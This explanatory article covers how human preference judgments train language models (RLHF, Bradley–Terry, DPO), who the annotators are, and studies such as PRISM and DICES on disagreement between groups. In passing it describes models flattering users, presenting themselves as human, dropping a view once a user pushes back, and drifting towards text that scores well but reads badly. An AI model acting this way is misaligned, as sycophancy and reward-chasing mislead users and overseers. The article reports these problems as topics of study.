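# Annotator Diversity and Pluralistic Alignment: Who Supplies the Preferences That Train Language Models

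## How do people's judgments train a language model?

Annotator diversity is how much the people whose judgments train an AI system differ in background, values or taste. It matters for language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers tune these models on human judgments of which answer is better. The people who make these judgments are called annotators, and those who contribute to one training dataset form its annotator pool. A pool is far smaller than the public that uses the model, and its members' preferences may differ from the public's or from one another's. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and whether it is a problem of fairness or of quality.

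Human judgments enter late in a model's training. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. At this stage, the model continues text but doesn't really answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush and then went on at length about executive orders and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3, a model that had gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences. These later stages, called post-training, include imitation of good example answers, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF dominated discussion of post-training in early 2023 and is now one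 part among several. It is still used where no program can check the answer, as with advice, tone, or questions on which people disagree.

### From a choice to a score

A language model might be asked whether the city should expand car-free streets, an example question from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026). The model writes two answers. Answer A argues for a broad expansion, and answer B argues for leaving car access as it is. An annotator reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the choice are stored together as a preference pair.

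Annotators are asked to choose between answers rather than score each one out of ten because consistent scoring is hard. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to language models, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Annotators can also produce many comparisons at once by ranking several answers. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Some projects also ask how strongly the annotator prefers the winner, but, as Lambert notes, training commonly reduces the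 reply to a win or loss, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

To learn from such records, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The formula predicts that A wins about 73% of comparisons with B. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

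Nobody writes these scores down by hand. A second network, the reward model, computes them. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the quantity

−log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer)).

Suppose the reward model starts with equal scores for the two answers about car-free streets, and the annotator chooses A. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice: 0.5 here, 0.27 if A already leads by one point, and 0.88 if B leads by two. Choices the model rated as less likely therefore change the scores more. If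 a hundred annotators compared these two answers and 73 chose A, training on those choices alone would settle with A about one point ahead, where the predicted share choosing A matches the observed share.

The same parameters score every text, so adjusting them for one pair also shifts the scores of other answers that resemble A or B, including answers to other questions. One pair has little effect by itself, but Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model to rankings on about 33,000 prompts. The model could then score any answer to any prompt without a person reading it.

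### From a score to a changed model

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Annotators' choices affect this stage only through the scores.

Left to itself this procedure goes wrong. The reward model is an imitation of human judgment, accurate at best on text similar to what annotators saw, and a language model that chases its scores without limit will drift towards text that scores well and reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues observed that training for positive sentiment alone would yield incoherent passages. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The quantity they maximise is

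average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model as it was before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities under π have moved from those under π_ref, and it is zero when the two are the same. The developer chooses the number β, which sets how heavily this movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety, because without it the model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

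This problem has an exact solution. The best model under the penalty gives each answer a probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. In words, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose the starting model gives only our two answers, each half the time, and A scores one point higher because 73% of annotators preferred it. With β = 4, the tuned model gives A 56% of the time. With β = 1, it gives A 73% of the time, which happens to match the annotators. With β = 0.25, it gives A 98% of the time, so the answer that 27% of annotators preferred appears only 2% of the time. How well a minority preference is represented therefore depends partly on β, a setting that has nothing to do with who the annotators were. It also depends on the starting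 model, because an answer that had a probability of zero before tuning stays at zero however high its score. Actual training only approximates this solution, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target by a shorter road. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that it expresses the score in terms of the model:

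r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is awkward to compute. It is also identical for every answer to the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the annotator's choice that contains the language model and its starting point and no separate reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log [π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log [π(B)/π_ref(B)]).

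The developer can now fit the language model to the preference pairs directly. Training on our one pair makes A more probable relative to B, and the change is larger the more wrongly the model currently ranks the two. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning it replaced. Those tests did not settle which method is better for larger systems, and Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has kept its advantage despite the extra engineering. The choice of method matters less than it might seem for the question of who annotates, because DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula.

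### One score per answer, whoever is asking

The score in that formula, r(x, y), depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who judged the answer or who will later read it. A shopkeeper who relies on deliveries and a parent who cycles to school may rank the two answers about car-free streets in opposite orders, but the formula still assigns each answer one score. Users can partly work around this by describing their situation in the prompt, since the score may vary with the prompt. But in the standard recipe, the reward model's input does not include which annotator made which choice.

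A 73% preference for A can come from annotators who all lean towards A but sometimes waver, or from a pool in which 73 of 100 people would always choose A and 27 would always choose B. Bradley–Terry gives both pools the same one-point gap, and for the divided pool the result is a compromise that may suit few of its members. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that methods of this kind fit an "average" preference and treat human variation as noise. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure for training InstructGPT fits a model to what "a specific group of people" said they preferred, chiefly the project's own annotators and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense. A year later Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and concluded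 that it was still unclear how to collect and use feedback well where preferences are highly subjective.

### What it would mean to serve people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems serve people whose values differ, instead of following one averaged set of values. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it, and the example of car-free streets shows how they differ. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a city where 50% of residents want a broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

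- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Its reply lays out all three positions and what speaks for each. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that a public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable here if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
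- **Steerable pluralism.** The model adopts a perspective on request. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it works out what follows for the streets from that priority and keeps to it.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model answers in the proportions found in a population. Asked many times, it argues for broad expansion in about half its replies, for exemptions in 30% and for the present arrangement in 20%.

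Each form of pluralism has a weakness. Someone must decide which views are reasonable enough to include in an Overton reply, and a poor choice produces false balance. A steerable model may produce a stereotype of the group it was asked to represent. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It also needs a target population, and a general-purpose assistant has no obvious one, so the distributional approach suits simulated opinion surveys better than customer service. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions.

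The survey by Wu and Bodhwani, which covers work up to October 2026, keeps the three forms of pluralism and adds a second layer, which is whose preferences set the standard. These may be the preferences of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. The distinction matters because a model can match a population overall while misrepresenting the groups within it. For example, if 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour an option, a model that swaps the two figures still reproduces the overall 50–50 split. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 stated both a form of pluralism and a human standard clearly enough to classify. Most of those 29 studied steerable or distributional pluralism, and none tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

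Researchers disagree about where personalization, which fits a model to a single user, belongs in this scheme. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts it as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as separate, which seems right, because accurately predicting one person's preferences doesn't show whether a model represents the disagreements within a population.

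Other papers from 2026 question the definitions. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that the three forms describe sets of answers, whereas a user sees one conversation. A model could cover every view of the car-free streets across its many users and still drop whichever view it had offered as soon as a user pushed back. The paper therefore proposes also testing whether disagreement stays visible under pressure. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the three forms don't adequately describe how societies organise and contest values, and that matching a population's proportions also means considering the power and position behind them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would instead require models to meet minimum objective standards and reserve Overton and steerable pluralism for legitimate trade-offs between values.

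These are all standards for what a model does, and none directly specifies who should annotate. For example, a developer might get an Overton reply by sampling many answers from a model and combining them, without any new annotators. The case for a diverse pool therefore needs a separate argument, and people have made two.

One argument for a varied annotator pool is that fairness requires it. If a model serves a varied public, the people whose judgments shape it should be comparably varied, because otherwise some users live with a standard that others set. The other argument is that a narrow pool produces a less capable model. "Less capable" could mean less often correct on tasks with right answers, less accurate in predicting what users outside the pool want, or able to produce a smaller range of good answers. The two claims need different evidence because either could be true without the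 other. Unequal influence over a model, for example, could be unfair even if it didn't make the answers worse.

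## Who gives the feedback, and in what role?

InstructGPT's annotator pool is one of the oldest and the one outsiders know most about. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which sells training data. Candidates first had to pass a test. The researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and they graded the candidate's own replies to delicate prompts. As rough guides, they set the pass marks at 75% agreement and six out of seven for the written replies. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. OpenAI said that it could not legally hire by demographic group, so this question was the nearest it came to selecting for diversity.

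Nineteen of the contractors later answered a voluntary survey about themselves.

| Attribute | Answers |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven other nationalities at about 5% each |
| Age | 18–24: 26%; 25–34: 47%; 35–44: 11%; 45–54: 11%; 55–64: 5% |
| Education | High school 11%, undergraduate degree 53%, master's degree 37% |

So few people replied that each one accounts for about five percentage points, and roughly half the pool did not reply. Those who did were young, highly educated and mostly not American. OpenAI had also picked them partly because their judgments agreed with those of its researchers, so their range of nationalities is weak evidence that their judgments varied.

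OpenAI tested whether the model had learned only these annotators' tastes. It hired a second group from the same two suppliers, without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the original annotators did. The researchers also split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices and used them to predict the fifth group's. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices were in the training data. The learned preferences therefore carried over well to similar people, but neither test included annotators from other suppliers, and only about 1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgment. Users chose most of the questions, since about 80% of those prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The company had admitted these customers from a waiting list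 that began with its own employees.

An earlier OpenAI project, which trained models to summarise text, had a similar mix of annotators. Of the 21 who answered its survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argued in the project's paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, that where people might disagree about what a model should do, the annotators should include members of the groups the model will affect.

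### What developers have disclosed since

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published comparable detail in 2022. It hired workers in the United States through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The pool was 68% White and less international than OpenAI's, but its members had more freedom to disagree. Anthropic did not screen them for agreement with its researchers or with one another, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking.

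Little of this kind has appeared since. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) graded how fully the public documentation of six model families from five companies, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, answered ten questions. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever given detailed information, and all three gave much less, or none, in later releases. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but not how many people made them or who they were. Google wrote that it considers gender presentation, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects but did not specify whether these include preference data. Chalkidis found nothing on how OpenAI recruited annotators for its models after InstructGPT.

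Publishing the data would help only if developers also recorded who made each choice. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that the major preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several judgments into one. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset first included only the mean of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers treat a preference dataset like a survey by naming the target population, recruiting to quotas, and recording annotators' backgrounds so that under-represented groups can be given more weight afterwards.

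Chalkidis gives commercial secrecy, the obvious explanation for the silence, less weight than three others: companies now write mainly about reasoning and new abilities, the collection of human feedback may have changed too little to be worth describing, and models now generate much of the data. Even so, recent reporting shows that companies still hire human annotators in large numbers.

### Who does the work now

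*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors work on real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads what the user wrote, sometimes with a summary of that user's earlier requests, and notes what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and critiques several replies, so the feedback relies on a stranger's guess about the user's wishes. OpenAI removes usernames and filters the chats for personal details, though it acknowledges that some get through. The project is partly meant to make ChatGPT less flattering and less inclined to present itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

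Other OpenAI projects are larger and can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document reported by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some of these contractors have a chatbot do the judging for them. All three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed said that reviewers are told not to use AI, two said that people had lost their jobs for it, and one admitted having done it. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. We can't tell from a few anonymous accounts how common any of this is. But if many annotators use the same chatbot, a pool of thousands contains far fewer independent opinions than people. The ban on AI may also narrow the pool. Reviewers who check other contractors' work aren't allowed to use translation or grammar tools,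 which must make the job harder for anyone writing in a second language.

Many of the newer annotators are specialists. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for work on ChatGPT, told Cox that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement". International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reported pay above $50 an hour on some assignments. Nieman Lab wrote in 2025 about journalists who did similar work on Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, and one reported earning $17 to $20 an hour on most projects. The Guardian's reporting on Google, reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), described thousands of people who check answers in fields from medicine to astrophysics. At GlobalLogic, one of the firms that employ them, most are in the United States and work in English.

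Specialists often do more than choose between two answers. In one project described in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal replies and detailed checklists of what made those replies ideal. A person or program can then use the checklist to grade other answers to the same prompt. Hiring experts should help catch errors such as a wrong drug dose, but it also makes the pool of annotators more educated than the public. That matters when they judge how much explanation an ordinary reader wants.

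Ordinary users also contribute, but less visibly. International Business Times reports that consumer ChatGPT plans allow OpenAI to train on conversations unless the user opts out. A conversation does not necessarily yield a preference pair, though votes on public websites are closer to that kind of data. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's early reward models started from votes on sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, and Meta also drew on Stack Exchange for Llama 2. These preferences came from whoever happened to vote on those sites.

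Models now make many of the judgments. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles, a model picks whichever of two answers fits the principles better, and training uses that choice as it would an annotator's. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) notes that in early studies such AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. People still shape the result, because they write the principles and because the model learned what words like "harmful" mean from human writing. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chooses the principles. When researchers tried it with Anthropic, the group was about 1,000 adults, all from the United States.

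Human choices are now probably a small part of training by volume. Meta wrote of Llama 3 that "most of our training data is model-generated", and Chalkidis could not tell from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic documents whether the companies used human preference data at all. But a modest number of human choices can still have a large influence, because a reward model applies what it learned from them to every answer it scores. Companies would also be unlikely to pay thousands of contractors for judgments that made no difference. Xu and colleagues think, however, that pretraining text probably affects a model's values more than preference data does. Human preferences probably still matter most where no program can check the answer, and changing the annotator pool would probably have its main effect there.

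The people who commission annotation may know little about who does it. In *A hunt for the Snark* (2023), Kapania, Taylor and Wang interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed 44. Most of their employers were probably not training chat assistants at the time, so the study is about annotation in general. The practitioners had thoughtful ideas about annotator diversity but rarely planned data collection around it. Some couldn't see whom their suppliers hired, and others didn't know how to turn diversity into a practical requirement. The researchers traced the reluctance to a habit of treating good data as neutral and objective, which leaves no obvious place for differences between annotators.

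### Three roles for an annotator

That habit makes sense for only some annotation tasks. Coyne argues that developers use annotators in three different roles, usually without saying which. Each role calls for different people, checks and ways of handling disagreement.

In the first role, extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. A suitable instruction would be "Which best fits company policy?" The best annotators are those who most reliably predict what the designers would choose, and the designers can test them on examples the designers have already judged. An annotator who disagrees with the designers is wrong. Coyne accepts that complaints about an unrepresentative pool are therefore misplaced here, and that one would even expect annotators to resemble the designers.

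In the second role, annotators supply evidence, and the kind of annotator the developer needs depends on the question. If the question has a factual answer, the developer needs people who know the subject. Their agreement is then a reasonable check, because if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Variety can help if different people notice different errors, but that argument belongs with the case about capability. If the question is what a community thinks, annotation is more like an opinion poll, and the developer needs a representative sample or people who are unusually good at predicting what others think. A 60–40 split is then a finding, and dropping annotators because they disagree with the rest would falsify it.

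In the third role, authority, annotators act as representatives, and their judgment counts because of whom they stand for, whether or not it matches a correct answer. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" and says that the group must be a random or representative selection of the public and that the company must agree to be bound by it. Because representatives don't have to agree with the company or with one another, the company can check only that the selection was fair and that people took the task seriously. When representatives disagree, they have equal standing, so the conflict should be settled by a fair rule. This is usually majority voting, although a lasting minority may need more protection than that gives. Whether annotators should have such authority is a question about fairness.

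| Role | Whom to pick | How to check the work | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers | Someone has misread the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among them, or an outside test | At least one of them is wrong |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good predictors of its views | Quality of the sample, not agreement | The community is divided |
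| Authority | A random or representative group | Fairness of the selection, not agreement | A conflict that needs a fair rule |

Real projects mix these roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI selected annotators for agreement with its researchers and wrote that it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. But OpenAI also used the question about cultural groups to look for knowledge its researchers lacked, which belongs to the role of evidence. Anthropic's 2022 project fits evidence better, but the researchers' views could still reach the annotators through a chat channel for discussing hard cases. Instructions are also often unclear. An annotator told to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could apply the company's standard, a personal one or the public's. Coyne suggests that this confusion may explain some of the low agreement among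 annotators. If so, a developer could increase agreement by rewording the question, without changing the pool of annotators.

Some of these roles can be combined. If a company wants its model to follow community standards, annotators who report those standards accurately also carry out the company's wishes. But extension and authority cannot be combined, because the company would be choosing representatives for agreeing with it.

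### A coding answer, a joke and abortion

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts dates, and a model gives two answers. Whether each answer works is a factual question, so a competent programmer is a better annotator here than a representative sample of the public, and two programmers who disagree can run the code. But the answers also have other qualities, such as how much they explain. Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into its parts and collecting each part separately, and would largely leave matters of style to the designers, perhaps with evidence about what customers like. Professional programmers would be a poor source of that evidence if many of the customers were beginners.

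When some people find a joke offensive, the useful evidence is what a community thinks of it. A developer that kept only annotators who agree with one another would lose the range of opinion it was trying to measure. The developer must also choose which community to ask, because no sampling method makes that choice. If the joke is about a small minority, a proportional sample will include few members of that minority. Coyne notes that when the question is whether something does harm, the people affected may see what others miss, so a wide range of annotators matters more than exact proportions. Evidence about opinion or harm does not settle whether the model should tell the joke when asked, which is a policy decision for the designers or whoever has authority over them.

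The question of whether abortion is wrong has parts of both kinds. Doctors and lawyers can supply evidence on medical risk and current law, and a survey can measure public opinion. None of this determines whether the model should argue for one side, set out several views or decline to answer. Coyne thinks evidence is the wrong role where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, which leaves extension and authority. Under extension, the company remains plainly responsible for what its model tells people, but a few employees set the policy for everyone who asks. For political controversies, Coyne prefers authority. The paper's worked example, whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election, is a weaker example than abortion because that question has a known answer, which a representative body could vote to withhold.

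The contractors in the documented pools do not meet the conditions for authority. Their employers hired them for skill, availability or agreement, and no company has committed to following their choices. If a company removed dissenting annotators and presented the remaining judgments as the public's view on abortion, it would still be applying its own policy. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", in which blame for the model's answers appears to pass to the annotators while the company keeps control.

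## Do different people prefer different answers?

Replacing a few dozen contractors with a representative sample of the public will change a model only if the two groups judge answers differently. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the broadest evidence on whether people do. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and joined through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Britain and the United States each had a sample of 300 people, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and the rest came from 33 smaller national samples. Everyone spoke English, and the sample as a whole was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

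Participants first answered a survey about themselves and how they wanted an AI model to behave. Most then talked with 21 language models, producing 8,011 conversations. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, participants had no guidelines about what made an answer good.

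People in the survey largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness are important, giving them average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average score for that was 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

People also reacted differently to identical text. In 40 cases, two or more participants sent the same message and received the same answer, and their highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When eight people said hello and a model replied "Hello! How can I assist you today?", the scores ranged from 21 to 100. In 44 other cases, one person saw the same answer twice because two models had produced it, and those scores differed by only 6 points on average. People were far more consistent with themselves than with one another. But the repeated answers appeared side by side,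 which made it easy to score them alike, and some of the gap between people may come from how they use a slider. Kirk and colleagues note that someone who gives low scores throughout could be a harsh rater or could belong to a community that all the models serve badly.

### What people ask about and which models they like

PRISM first tested whether different people raise different topics. It sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and estimated how the chance of raising each one varied with gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. About 11% of these relationships were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But people with different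 backgrounds often asked the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Of the clusters of nearly identical messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce.

A second analysis ranked the models by people's preferences. The researchers imagined a user who repeatedly compares their current model with a randomly chosen rival and switches with a probability equal to the share of comparisons that the rival won. A model's score is the share of time this user would spend with it in the long run. The ranking depended on which people were sampled. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, while a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also depended on the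 topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

Some of this movement is probably noise. Each regional ranking relies on fewer people than the overall one, and random draws of 100 participants did not reliably separate the ten leading models. People can also prefer one model to another for reasons other than values. Other things equal, participants scored longer answers higher and refusals about nine points lower, though the text features the researchers tested explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

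### When one group chooses for everyone

PRISM's third analysis is the closest to the question of who should annotate. The ideal experiment would train one model on each group's judgments and test it on everyone else. Kirk and colleagues used a simpler substitute in which a group picks its favourite existing model and everyone has to use it. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative US sample, and also groups of 100 made up only of men, only of White people, or only of people aged 45 and over. Each group picked the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers repeated the draws many times and measured how well the chosen models suited the whole sample and the people outside each restricted group.

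They measured this "welfare" in two ways:

- **Mean rating.** The researchers take each person's average score for the chosen model's opening answers, then average across people. This captures how much people like the model, but it assumes that a score of 70 means the same to everyone.
- **Mean choice.** For each person who saw the model, the researchers take the share of those occasions on which that person rated it highest, then average across people. This avoids comparing scores between people, but it counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one.

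Larger representative groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population. Groups of men chose worse for the US sample as a whole than mixed groups of the same size. Measured by mean rating, however, groups of 100 White people chose models that suited the whole sample better than those chosen by representative groups of 100, although non-White people were worse off. Across repeated draws, the White groups were at least as likely as the representative groups to reach any given level of average welfare. This may be because the White groups' ratings varied less from draw to draw, so they more reliably chose a model that the majority liked. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement and missed that non-White people were worse off.

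No model came close to satisfying everyone. The best one in the US sample had a mean choice of 45%, meaning that a participant who saw it alongside three others picked at random had an expected 45% chance of choosing it, compared with 25% if people chose at random. The chance of preferring it to all 20 rivals at once could only be lower. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone in a population. The 45% figure alone is weaker evidence of different tastes than it looks, because four equally good models would each win only about a quarter of the time even if everybody had the same taste. The conclusion also needs the other evidence, especially the different scores for identical answers and the groups' different favourites.

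The analysis for Britain gave similar results, but the samples were small, and people in different groups may have favoured different models because they asked different questions. The models are also old. The researchers collected the data in November and December 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the best available, and told the models to limit their answers to 50 words. The rankings therefore don't show which current model is best, although the differences between people may remain.

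### The same people two years later, and newer models

There is some direct evidence that people's preferences have stayed stable. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025. Their daily use of language models had risen from 5% to 32%, but when they saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

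The researchers also tested whether these personal preferences were useful for training. Each participant talked to four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. The first was the original model. The researchers tuned the second with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third in the same way but with an adjustment learned for each person. The fourth received a written description of the participant, based either on demographics alone or on demographics plus that person's earlier conversations and ratings.

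| Version of Llama | Share of opening choices won | Average rating compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings plus a personal adjustment | 31.8% | 5.8 points higher |
| Pooled ratings | 28.5% | 4.3 points higher |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the person | 17.7% | 3.6 points lower |

Most of the gain came from training on the pooled ratings, and the personal adjustment added only about 1.5 points. This could mean that people's tastes are mostly shared, or that about 50 ratings per person are too few to learn what is distinctive about someone. Length also complicates the comparison, because the tuned models wrote longer answers, which participants tended to prefer. The version with personal descriptions wrote the shortest. After the researchers controlled for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank considerably, while the personally adjusted model kept a significant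 lead over the original. The experiment had no model tuned on a narrow pool, so it can't show whether the diversity of the pooled ratings helped.

The largest test of newer models is by Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages to two models at once. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among Britons under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Prolific has a commercial interest in finding that sampling matters, but it has published the data.

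These differences are real but moderate. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall with a probability of 96%, and its lead was clearest among older people. Further down, many models had nearly equal scores, so a small difference in taste could move a model several places. A more direct measure is how often two groups prefer opposite models in the same comparison. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies this measure to votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare models, and reports substantial differences between groups. However, a group that has cast few votes on a pair can appear to hold the opposite preference by chance.

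Petrova and colleagues' participants rarely disagreed about safety, because they usually saw no difference between the models. On "Trust, Ethics & Safety", 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when participants judged the overall winner. Ordinary conversations about health, sport or cooking give people little reason to judge whether a model is safe. To find out whether people disagree about safety, researchers need conversations that raise the issue.

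### Disagreement about what is safe

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into saying something harmful. For the main part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, whereas most annotation projects collect three to five judgments per item. The researchers recruited roughly evenly across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and later removed 19 people for careless work. Annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a "yes" to any of them counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

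By this rule, just over 60% of the individual judgments were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". About 20% of the conversations had no clear majority, according to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), a report of a lecture by Aroyo. In an earlier study, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues collected 40 judgments on each of 990 conversations from people in India and the United States. About a quarter of the conversations split the annotators nearly evenly. With only three to five annotators per item, many of these would have seemed to have a clear majority. The conversations were chosen to be difficult, though, so these shares would be too high for everyday chatbot use.

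Adding annotators didn't bring the majority closer to expert opinion either. The majority disagreed with Google's safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts write the guidelines for such work, so they may have been applying a company standard that the other annotators didn't share.

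Some of the disagreement is between demographic groups. In one conversation, a person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black annotators called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence in the United States explains the gap.

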